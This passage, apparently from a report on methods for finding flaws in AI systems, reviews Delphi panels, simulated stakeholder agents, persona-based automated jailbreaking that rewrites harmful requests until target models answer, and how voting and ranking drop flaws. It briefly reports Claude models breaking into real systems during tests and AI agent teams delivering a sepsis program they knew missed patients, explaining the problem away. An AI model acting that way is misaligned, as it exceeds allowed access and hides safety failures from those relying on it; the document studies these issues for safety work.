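1. The organiser asks each expert for an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers without names.
3. Each expert revises the estimate or keeps it, and may explain why.
4. The organiser repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing much, and then combines them.

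In a Delphi group, nobody has to wait for a turn, and participants can't tell whether an argument came from a junior employee or a director. Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on the method in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people's separate estimates in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two.

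These results concern estimates, such as forecasts and quantities, so they don't show that a Delphi panel finds more flaws. An organiser can use the opening round to ask experts what could go wrong, and that round then works like a nominal group. The 272-expert survey of AI risks started from a fixed list instead.

Anonymity is harmful when one person knows much more than the rest. Suppose seven people estimate the probability that a change in the companion's personality will seriously distress some users. Six guess 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 15%. The support worker, who read dozens of desperate messages after the last update, answers 90%. The median is 10% with or without the support worker's answer. In an anonymous summary, the 90% looks like an eccentric guess or a typing error. If the others knew who had written it, several would probably change their minds.

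Expert roles work by making it clear to everyone who knows what, and anonymity removes that information. Written reasons can restore some of it, if the support worker mentions the messages and the others read the explanation. An organiser could also ask people to mark each answer as something they have seen, heard about or worked out. The panel would learn more from job titles, but on a panel of seven, "customer support" may be enough to identify someone.

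Whether panel members should be anonymous depends on why they might stay silent. If they have similar evidence but different ranks, anonymity loses little information and protects those who disagree. If they have different evidence and little reason to fear speaking up, they should probably know who is speaking. If they differ in both rank and evidence, the panel could collect flaws anonymously, then let people choose whether to identify themselves in the discussion.

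### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

In some procedures, people make private judgements before and after a group discussion. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts study the question and write down an estimate alone. They then see and discuss one another's answers before giving a second estimate in private. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording, and members don't have to agree, because the organiser combines the final estimates mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the discussion made people's answers more accurate.

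They used the protocol in a two-hour online workshop about AI and cybercrime. The experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model, starting from a figure of 25% for a group without such help. The organisers then showed them five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and asked how the probability would change if each were the hardest the model could solve. For each exercise, experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five minutes to talk, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

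Murray and colleagues divided the experts into two small groups because larger groups tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. They put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and included people from the public and private sectors in both. This should make it harder for one employer's view to dominate a group or for someone to defer to a colleague, although the workshop had no other arrangement for comparison. These are the estimates for the two easiest exercises:

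| Exercise | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | A (four people) | 27–35%, average 30% | 28–29%, average 28% |
| Easiest | B (three people) | 25–75%, average 42% | 25.5–30%, average 27% |
| Second easiest | A (four people) | 35–55%, average 43% | 35–45%, average 42% |
| Second easiest | B (three people) | 25–30%, average 27% | 27–28%, average 28% |

Group members' answers moved closer together when they talked. One person in group B lowered their answer from 75% to 30% after seeing that the others had answered about 25%. That person may have misunderstood the question, learned something from the others or given in, and the numbers would look the same in all three cases. Some experts did misunderstand the question, and the organisers excluded two from the results for that reason.

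The two groups reached different estimates. Group A argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable model would help them a great deal. Group B argued that the exercises are tidy puzzles, while making real malware involves many connected problems. Murray and colleagues attribute the difference in estimates to these arguments, which the groups settled on separately. But the groups' first estimates for the second exercise were already about 16 points apart, before they had discussed it. Either the conversation about the easiest exercise had already influenced them, or their members held different views from the start.

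Too few experts took part to decide between these explanations. Nine attended, two left halfway through, and after exclusions only five usable estimates remained for the third exercise, two of them from group B. The combined results suggested that 2024 models raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. That estimate is out of date, but the disagreement over whether puzzles can predict real attacks applies to any model.

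Using two groups revealed this disagreement. A single group might have settled on one line of reasoning and reported a narrow range, and readers would have mistaken the experts' agreement for certainty. A panel searching for flaws could also split in two and compare the halves' lists before merging them. Flaws that only one half raised would show where the two discussions diverged, and the overlap between the lists would allow a capture-recapture estimate of how many flaws remain unfound.

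In a result closer to flaw-finding, workshop participants asked about details the organisers had left out of the scenario: how well defended the victim was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. The organisers concluded that future scenarios needed to be more precise. Discussion can therefore reveal problems in a scenario even when people's estimates remain far apart.

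Preparation and discussion don't necessarily make experts agree. Whitehead and Curtis describe how seven experts, five specialists and two generalists, judged five models of groundwater flow for a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The experts had a month to read the material and ask for more, received training on three common biases, and discussed the models, but they still disagreed sharply about which models were plausible. Consulting only one expert, or pressing all seven to agree, would have hidden how uncertain the question was.

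### A long debate about AI risk

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an attempt to settle a disagreement about AI through adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. The collaboration followed a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, described by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, in which large disagreements remained between experts and skilled general forecasters after four stages of deliberation.

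The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to work during April and May 2023 on the question of how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, who were mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and wanted ones that events would settle by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing.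 The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon disaster might come and what form it might take.

This was a hard test of discussion, because the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly and had probably already heard many of the arguments. Someone who has never thought about emotional dependence on chatbots might learn a lot from an hour with a support worker. Other adversarial collaborations have had more mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in one reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

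Agreement on a probability also matters less in a search for flaws, since a panel can list a flaw that half its members consider unlikely. The cruxes may be more useful to such a panel than the forecasts. One of the strongest cruxes was whether, before 2030, an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A red team can test for those abilities while the two sides still disagree about what they would lead to.

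## Using AI to stand in for missing participants or prompt the group

A panel can only discuss what its members know, and people with the missing knowledge may be hard to recruit. The companion chatbot's developers may not know any dependent users, or may lack the time and money to invite them. They could use an AI model to simulate those users or generate a list of possible risks for the panel to discuss. Either would be cheap, and nobody would have to relive a painful experience. But the model's output may leave out what dependent users know, especially if they have never written it down.

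The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Three of the main studies share an author, Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs, and all three use a companion chatbot as an example.

### A network of simulated stakeholders

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) introduces a procedure in which AI agents play people with a stake in a system. Each agent is a language model instructed to take a particular role.

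1. The researchers start with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. They ask the model, in each role, who else the system affects or who has influence over it. They add the new roles, merge near-duplicates and repeat until nothing new appears or they reach a set limit.
2. They link each role to the roles it suggested, then remove weak links and any loops, so that risks pass through the network in one direction.
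3. Each agent lists risks from its role's point of view. In later rounds it also receives the risks listed by the agents that link to it.
4. The researchers rank each risk by adding up the network scores of the roles that raised it.

They tried several network scores, including degree (the number of links a role has) and betweenness (how often a role lies on the shortest route between two others). Betweenness is high for a role that connects groups with little other contact.

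A network might consist of four engineers who all know one another, four carers who all know one another, and a parent who knows one engineer and one carer and is the only connection between the two groups. The parent has two links, but all 16 routes from an engineer to a carer pass through the parent. If the three engineers who don't know the parent all raise a risk, it scores nine by degree (three links each) and zero by betweenness. A risk that only the parent raises scores two by degree and 16 by betweenness. Ranking by betweenness therefore favours risks from people between groups, on the theory that they notice things neither group would, but it doesn't check whether the risks are real.

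### Who takes part and how they are linked

Zhou and colleagues compared three types of network. In a hierarchical network, risks pass from higher-authority roles to lower ones. In a random network, the links between roles are arbitrary. A small-world network has tight clusters of related roles and a few links between distant clusters. Five specialists in AI ethics rated the results for novelty and for a combination of other qualities, such as plausibility and severity, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 1-to-5 scale.

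| How the AI produced and ranked the risks | Combined quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several agents, no network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Hierarchical network, by degree | 3.73 | 2.95 |
| Random network, by degree | 3.90 | 3.05 |
| Small-world network, by degree | 4.05 | 3.18 |
| Random network, by betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |
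| Small-world network, by betweenness, original five roles only | 3.19 | 2.36 |

The hierarchical network did no better than agents with no network. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents playing middle managers may have toned down unusual warnings before passing them on, though they didn't test this explanation. The small-world network did best, but the choice of roles mattered much more than the network's shape. Replacing random links with a small-world network raised novelty from 3.22 to 3.48, while letting the agents suggest further roles raised it from 2.36 to 3.48. With only the original five roles, the small-world network's output was barely more novel than that of a single prompt.

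We can learn little from these scores about whether the agents found anything that people had missed. Zhou and colleagues compared the AI-generated risks with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had brainstormed in eight workshops without a starting list. They found an AI-generated equivalent for 108 of the 244 (44%) and used only those matched risks to measure quality. The novelty score therefore left out any risk that an agent raised but no practitioner had thought of, even if it was important.

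One of the paper's examples shows the problem. The agent playing a parent received the top novelty score for warning that people might rely on the chatbot so much that their social lives suffer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already described this harm. The practitioners had raised it too, as "social alienation caused by chatbot overreliance".

The matching does roughly show what the agents missed. The researchers found no equivalent from any version of the system for 136 of the practitioners' 244 risks (56%). Some of these risks may have been false alarms, and the researchers may have overlooked some matches because they checked only the five most similar AI outputs for each risk. Still, a company that had replaced its workshops with the agents could have missed more than half of the risks its staff would have raised.

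### Giving people the network's list

Zhou and colleagues intend the agents' list as a starting point for people, and they tested it that way with 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five teams received a report listing risks from the practitioners' workshops, and six received a similar report with the same number of risks from the small-world network. Every team then used a Futures Wheel to explore the consequences of AI companions.

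| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list (5 teams) | Network's list (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Consequences of those | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The whole difference was in the outer rings. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network's list helped people think further ahead. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

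With only eleven teams, one talkative team could have raised its group's average by one risk or more. The paper calls the difference significant but doesn't report a statistical test or any measure of how much the teams varied. In a standard test, a gap of 5.5 risks would be significant only if the standard deviation between teams was about four or less.

No team started without a list, so the network's list might have seemed to help only because the practitioners' list held people back. The study also didn't test a list from a single prompt to an ordinary chatbot, which would make the network unnecessary if it worked just as well.

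The two lists were also written differently. Many of the practitioners' risks were fragments, such as "possibilities of scams" and "difficulties in legislating effectively". The network's were mostly full sentences that linked a cause to an effect, such as "users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly", which makes it easier to say what would happen next. Rewriting the practitioners' risks in the same style would have been a simple way to rule out this effect of wording.

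The teams also tended to find the kinds of risk that were on their lists. Teams with the network's list, which included overloaded servers and missed signs of a crisis, found an average of 3.5 risks about failures of the AI system itself, while the other teams found none. Teams with the practitioners' list, which began with hacking and data breaches, found slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 against 1.0). So a list can steer a team toward particular risks as well as broaden the range it considers. The practitioners had also warned that users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes, as the companion user did when he or she panicked after an update, but this risk isn't on the network's list as the paper prints it.

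Zhou and colleagues counted and categorised the risks the teams listed, but nobody rated them. By the third ring of a Futures Wheel, many entries may be far-fetched, so some of the extra risks were probably false alarms.

### Letting people think first

The practitioners' risks came from a larger project on using an AI assistant in panel discussions. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops with 54 participants. Some teams assessed a companion chatbot, and others assessed a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had the assistant, which could offer hints, suggest ideas, refine or group them, and look up real incidents.

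For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48% more "impacts". That figure combines benefits, risks and ways to reduce risks, and only the risks are flaws:

| Number of items | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

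The number of chatbot risks rose by 20%, while the number of benefits more than doubled. For the kidney system, risks rose by about 10%. (The paper's text gives the overall increase for kidneys as 22%, but the totals in its table imply 41%.)

Raters found the AI-assisted teams' chatbot risks more plausible, more likely and more severe, but hardly more novel, at 1.83 against 1.80 on a three-point scale. For the kidney system, they rated the AI-assisted teams' risks as more specific to that use and their remedies as more effective, but their benefits as less specific. None of the other ratings differed significantly. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. Far more people can judge a claim about chatbots than one about matching kidney donors.

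Judging from the design, the chatbot comparison had only three teams with AI and three without, each pair using a different brainstorming method. The kidney comparison had two of each. With so few teams, one unusually productive group could account for much of the difference, even though the raters scored hundreds of items.

After the chatbot workshops, people who had used the assistant were also less anxious, more confident in their ability to assess risks, and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. Govers and colleagues present this as an improvement, but it could be a warning sign for a panel whose job is to find flaws, since the extra ideas included so many benefits. Advocates of the pre-mortem, by contrast, value it partly because it makes people less confident in a plan.

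Govers and colleagues advise organisers to let people develop their own ideas before they consult the AI. An early version of the assistant offered ideas unprompted every five to seven minutes, and participants in the preparatory workshops called it intrusive and "patronising". The final version responded only when asked. Teams used it mostly when they ran out of ideas or time, and fewer than a quarter of their ideas came directly from it.

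It helps for a panel to list risks before seeing the AI's suggestions. A suggestion can steer people away from something they would otherwise have thought of, which one participant worried about. People who work out a risk themselves may also understand it better, which matters when they later have to explain or defend it. Recording the panel's list first also lets the organiser see what the panel and the AI each contributed and how much they overlap.

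The AI can then help people who are stuck. Govers and colleagues recommend that it first give hints about neglected areas, and later help more directly with grouping ideas and finding duplicates. Organisers should leave time to check its suggestions, because one participant noticed that the team became less critical of the tool when members were in a hurry.

However, the advice rests mainly on what participants preferred and how they chose to use the tool. Govers and colleagues did not randomly assign teams to use the AI early or late. Zhou and colleagues' experiment didn't compare early and late use either, because every team read a list before starting. A direct test would compare teams that see the AI's list at the start, halfway through, or never.

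The AI can also supply a situation and leave people to work out the risks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, had a language model write short stories about people using health products. In the user study, 79.1% of the harms named by people who had read no stories concerned privacy or wellbeing. Those who read stories spread their answers more evenly over 17 types of harm. This is promising for a panel that keeps returning to familiar risks, but if most of a product's flaws concern privacy, a panel that divides its attention equally may find fewer of them.

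### Personas in red teaming

Red teams have also used AI to imitate different people. In automated red teaming, a language model rewrites a set of harmful requests in many ways to find versions that a target model will answer. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) added a persona to this step, so that the language model rewrote each request as a particular person might. Some personas were experts with a motive for attacking the target model, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers wrote a few personas by hand and had a model generate the rest to suit each request.

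The method was tested on six models, all from before 2026. The diversity score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Personas | Average attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Expert, written by hand (best of two) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Experts, generated | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users, generated | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Generated expert personas produced prompts that were more varied and more successful than the standard method's. Ordinary-user personas made the prompts more varied but hardly more successful. Prompts from the two personas that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded slightly less often than prompts made without a persona.

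As with STAR's comparison of attackers, a higher success rate doesn't show that the personas found different harms. The diversity score doesn't show this either, because two prompts can contain the same request in completely different words.

The starting requests also limited what any persona could find. Deng and colleagues took up to 150 of them from HarmBench, the standard dataset with a fixed list of harms, and used the same ones every time. A simulated lonely user could rephrase a request for something dangerous, but would be unlikely to reveal that the chatbot encourages dependence. To learn whether personas widen a search, researchers would have to let the personas choose their own subjects, then count the distinct flaws that only the personas found.

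Deng and colleagues also built a version in which people write the personas. All 11 industry practitioners who tried it were surprised by some of its prompts and thought they would not have gone in those directions themselves. Their reactions are better evidence of new ideas than the success rates are, although everyone used the persona tool last, after practising with two other methods.

Organisers may be able to protect testers by having them describe an invented character instead of writing as "I". In an incidental finding, participants who wrote a persona as "I" were more reluctant to pursue harmful content than those who described an invented character. One said that writing "I" "felt too close". The *jibangdae* participants who became distressed had been provoking insults about themselves. An invented character might have given them some distance, but their tests might also have lost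 the detail that made them valuable.

### Sameness

Critics of simulated stakeholders object that agents built on one model will tend to overlook the same things, however many roles they play. By the coverage formula, a model with a 2% chance of raising a certain flaw on each run has a 45% chance of raising it at least once in 30 independent runs, but even 3,000 runs won't help if the chance on each run is zero.

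Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence that AI agents give similar answers each time an exercise is run. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, they had agents fill in Futures Wheels for a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app for arranging assisted dying. Six agents with different attitudes to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, worked separately, and the researchers repeated the exercise 30 times for each product. The mix of risk types barely changed between runs, with a similarity score above 0.95, where 1 means identical. New risks and benefits largely stopped appearing after about 20 runs. An organiser could take that as a sign that the search was complete, just as two panels of engineers with the same weakness would appear to have found nearly everything.

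But the lists included almost no environmental effects, and neither did those from the two other models the researchers tried. Seven specialists who reviewed the lists for the toy, the griefbot and the app added 19 risks, including electronic waste from discarded toys and the possibility that a child might tell the toy about being abused and no adult would ever find out.

A long list of risks can also contain overlapping entries. The agents' 21 representative risks for the companion chatbot include both "widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems" and "mental health emergencies rise globally". A panel that counted these as separate discoveries would overestimate its coverage.

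Researchers have responded by varying the agents, although this does not give a model knowledge it lacks. Fröhling and colleagues gave their agents different attitudes, which made the results more varied. Zhou and colleagues gave theirs different roles, told them to explore uncertain possibilities, and told the agents that merged the lists to keep minority views. Novelty rose when they added roles, which suggests that roles help, but they scored only risks that people had also raised.

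The instructions also affect what the AI suggests. Fröhling and colleagues' agents described broader social consequences than people did, while Govers and colleagues' assistant mostly suggested risks related to what the model could or couldn't do, and the human participants considered longer-term effects. The prompts probably explain much of this contrast, because Fröhling and colleagues asked explicitly for systemic consequences, whereas the assistant worked from a taxonomy of AI risks. An organiser who reads only one AI-generated list may therefore blame the limits of AI for gaps that come from the prompt.

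### Caricature

A simulated member of a group may behave the way outsiders imagine its members behave. Models learn from what people have written, and much of the writing about a stigmatised group comes from people outside it. A model asked to play a *jibangdae* graduate may produce the stereotype that a real graduate would object to. The panel would then have a misleading account of the harm and might believe it had consulted the people affected.

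Deng and colleagues found mild signs of this. They describe some of their generated personas as fairly stereotypical, and one practitioner thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members speaking. They recommend describing a persona's circumstances instead of supposed group traits. "Works nights and cares for a parent" gives a model more useful detail than an ethnic label. They also suggest having community members review or help write personas when the stakes are high, and regularly checking which identities a set of personas leaves out.

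These precautions are sensible, but they require involving the people the simulation was supposed to stand in for. Simulation may still save effort, since one dependent user could correct a persona that a company then uses in 50 tests. The company would first need to find that user and accept that one person can't speak for all dependent users.

### An excuse to skip real participants

The researchers agree that simulation should not replace participation. Zhou and colleagues tell companies to use their tool only to prepare for work with real people, and not to give its output to auditors or regulators as a substitute for stakeholders' testimony. They also think it could increase participation. If a simulated mental health advocate raises many of the serious risks, the organisers can argue for paying to recruit a real one.

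This could work in a company that already wants to consult people. But a warning in a research paper doesn't bind anyone. Two of the 11 practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study described the tool they used as a low-cost alternative to human red teamers when people or money are short, which is probably most of the time. A regulator could reduce the temptation to replace people by requiring companies to label each reported risk as coming from a person or a model, which would reveal when a company had consulted nobody.

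Simulation also can't satisfy people who defend participation as a right, because even a perfect imitation of a benefit claimant would give real claimants no say in the software that assesses them.

### When nobody checks the whole system

Agents can also affect one another's behaviour, as people do. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents on the same work. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. They could not do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. Each team had eight programmers and a manager that divided up the work.

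When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was used to build a program that detects sepsis, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower if a team built it than if one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five or less for another two. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's gap on one task therefore didn't predict its gap on the other.

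The researchers had another model read the agents' records to find out what went wrong on the sepsis task. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents treated it as someone else's job, explained it away or ignored it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news recommender.

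Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, having agents review one another's work, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead helped more. That agent was responsible for the whole system and was allowed to change anyone's part of it. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements that the manager shared with everyone.

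The agents in this study were all Claude models, and they were building products rather than looking for flaws, so the findings apply to panels only by analogy. But a panel that divides a system among specialists could easily have the same problem. For example, an engineer might check a chatbot's memory, a designer its tone and a marketing manager its notifications. Each part could pass without anyone asking how all three together affect a lonely user who encounters them every night. A simulated panel with one agent per role has the same gap unless someone assigns that question to an agent.

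An organiser could make one member responsible for examining the system as a whole, with the right to reopen parts others have approved. Telling everyone to consider the whole system may not be enough. The safety lead would also need to follow up on flaws the panel has already found, because some of the AI teams saw that their program was missing patients and delivered it anyway.

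## How voting, ranking and reporting remove flaws from the list

A panel can also notice a flaw but leave it out of its report. Someone has to reduce the panel's notes and ratings to a readable list, usually by voting, merging similar entries and ranking the rest. Managers may then decide how much of the list to share. A real flaw can be dropped at any of these steps, often without anyone meaning to hide it.

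### Three votes out of ten

Suppose a chatbot advises a *jibangdae* graduate to overcome discrimination by working harder, and ten people rate the reply. Three of them attended such universities and call it unsafe. The other seven see ordinary careers advice and call it safe. A majority vote records the reply as safe, and someone who sees only that label can't tell whether all ten raters agreed.

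The organiser could instead report that 30% of raters called the reply unsafe. That preserves the objection but not who made it, and three raters who misread the question would produce the same figure. Reporting by group would show that all three graduates objected and nobody else did. The organiser could also re-examine any reply that at least three of the ten raters call unsafe.

Each of these catches more flaws than a majority vote does, but also raises more false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful in a way that the graduates tend to recognise. A graduate objects to a harmful reply with probability 0.8, and an outsider does so with probability 0.1. Each person objects to a harmless reply by mistake with probability 0.1. In the last row, the outsiders include two more groups of three, and the organiser checks every group.

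| Rule for flagging a reply | Harmful replies flagged (of 20) | Harmless replies flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| At least six of the ten object | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| At least three of the ten object | 14.5 | 69 |
| At least two of the three graduates object | 17.9 | 27 |
| At least two of three object in any group | 18.0 | 80 |

The majority vote raises almost no false alarms because it flags almost no replies. With the three-vote threshold, someone has to check about 83 replies to find 14 or 15 harmful ones. The graduates' rule does best, but the organiser has to know beforehand whom to ask. Checking every group for a pattern nearly triples the false alarms, since some group will object by chance.

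A simple share has no fixed rate of false alarms, because the reader decides which percentages to follow up. Investigating everything at 30% or above gives the same results as the three-vote threshold.

Clearer instructions might help more than a different rule. If they cut mistaken objections from 10% to 2%, the three-vote threshold would flag about one harmless reply instead of 69. The organiser can also ask people why they disagree about a flagged reply, as STAR's arbitrators did, instead of treating the flag as final.

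### Disagreement among safety raters

An early dataset, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), made it possible to study such disagreements on a large scale. It contains over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 990 conversations received 60 to 70 sets of ratings from people in India and the United States. The same 123 Americans rated all of the other 350.

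The 123 raters answered 16 safety questions on subjects such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. A "yes" to any question meant the conversation was rated unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work. The remaining 104 rated conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time.

Safety experts at the company also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30% (about 105 conversations), the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4% (about 14). Anyone relying on the majority vote would therefore have missed the experts' objections to the first group.

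The majority wasn't necessarily wrong all 105 times. The experts write the company's guidelines for raters, so they may have objected to things that bother the company more than the public, such as a chatbot promoting a brand. The researchers also chose the conversations so that about half already had an "unsafe" label, which makes 34% a poor guide to ordinary chats.

Even in a carefully balanced pool, the other raters can outvote any one group. The largest ethnic group among the 104 raters was White people, with 25 members. If all 23 Black raters had objected to a conversation and nobody else had, 22% of the pool would have objected and the majority label would have been "safe". A minority's share would probably be smaller in a pool recruited without such care.

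Reporting by group has its own difficulties. Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic differences mattered more than others. Latino raters agreed with one another most on one measure of agreement, and White raters did on two others. They also wrote that they need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from disagreement caused by mistakes or badly designed questions.

The researchers removed people for signs of inattention, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A company that instead removed people for disagreeing with the majority would discard dissenting votes before counting them.

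Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, according to Aroyo and colleagues. If 30% of possible raters would object to a reply, a random panel of five will include no objector 17% of the time. Those panels would report that nobody objects, and no rule for combining their votes could recover the objection.

Later researchers have kept more of this information. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses DICES to illustrate a standard field for raters' demographics. Researchers can't report results by group unless they record this information. STAR kept every rating. The 2026 study of *jibangdae* stereotypes had no vote because the participants judged their own results.

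### Merging and ranking

Organisers rank flaws because attention and money are limited. In 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the final search covered about 481 million transcripts. No team of people could have read them all. A first scan for signs of internet access reduced them to 9.2 million, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those.

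If a company has 24 flaws on its list and enough money to fix six, and it doesn't rank them, it will probably fix the easiest ones or those whose finders complain the loudest. But the usual methods of shortening a list all tend to remove unusual flaws.

Organisers first merge similar reports, because panellists describe the same flaw in different words. Suppose one tester reports that a user of the companion chatbot panicked after an update, and 20 others report that people dislike its new colours. Merging all 21 reports under "unhappy with the update" creates a high-ranking entry, but the developers may respond only by restoring the old colours. Merging too little can also hide a flaw. If five people describe emotional dependence in five different ways and the organiser doesn't merge their reports, the list will contain five entries with one supporter each.

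Ranking flaws by how many panel members found them favors flaws that are easy to notice. On the earlier medical chatbot's panel of three engineers and two clinicians, an average of 1.7 members find a given technical flaw and 0.95 find a given social one. The clinicians were there to find the social flaws, yet this ranking would tend to put those flaws at the bottom, however much harm they do. In the videotape study of usability problems, 22% of the severe problems were on only one evaluator's list, so the ranking would have put them last too.

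Many organisations instead multiply a score for likelihood by a score for severity. Suppose both scores run from 1 to 5, and each step means ten times as likely or ten times as harmful. A rare disaster with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 scores 5. A more common nuisance with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 scores 6 and ranks higher, though its expected harm is only a tenth as large. Adding the scores works better on scales like these, because each extra point already represents a tenfold increase.

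Better arithmetic won't fix the ranking if the likelihood scores are guesses. An unfamiliar flaw has no record of past incidents, so people may rate its likelihood low because they have never heard of it happening. Its severity score can also be too low if the rubric doesn't cover the harm.

Averages also hide harm to small groups. If a flaw in a chatbot harms half of a group that makes up 1% of users, it harms 0.5% of users overall. A ranking by average harm places it below an equally serious flaw that harms 1% of all users, even though each member of the group faces a 50% risk.

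A company could rank flaws in other ways, such as favouring risks raised by people who connect separate groups, but any single ranking puts some flaws last. It could spend most of its budget according to the ranking and reserve the rest for flaws that might be severe but whose likelihood nobody knows. With money for six repairs, it might choose five by score and use the remaining money to investigate the most worrying flaw of unknown likelihood.

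### Pressure on the people who find flaws

Scores may matter less when managers don't want a finding at all. *Organization Matters*, an interview study of 17 people involved in red teaming in China, describes three ways organisations weaken red teams: resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

People resist findings that threaten a product or its schedule. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. The managers who stopped the attack on weather-prediction software at first liked the red team's fabricated disaster reports, which they thought might attract attention on social media, but later became furious.

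The defenders also outranked and outnumbered the red teamers. In a government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A junior tester who finds a fault in the basic design has to persuade the people who built it, some of whom may influence the tester's career.

Inertia affects even teams that nobody openly obstructs. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs where the training suggests, which makes their attacks predictable. A manager on another team told testers to avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had defended against them. If that assumption was wrong, the team would have missed flaws that any attacker could look up.

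"Mediocracy" means doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least". At a social media company, four testers split a list of banned keywords among themselves and discussed only those keywords when they met. A tester on such a team might notice a different kind of harm and have nowhere to record it.

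These accounts come mostly from testers, and only one interviewee was a product manager. A manager who stops an attack could have a good reason that the testers don't know about, such as a risk to equipment in use. The study also has too few interviewees to show how often organisations suppress findings.

### What outside reviewers concluded

An outside reviewer with access to unpublished material can spot omissions from a company's report that readers can't. Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, includes a part on misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers did not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

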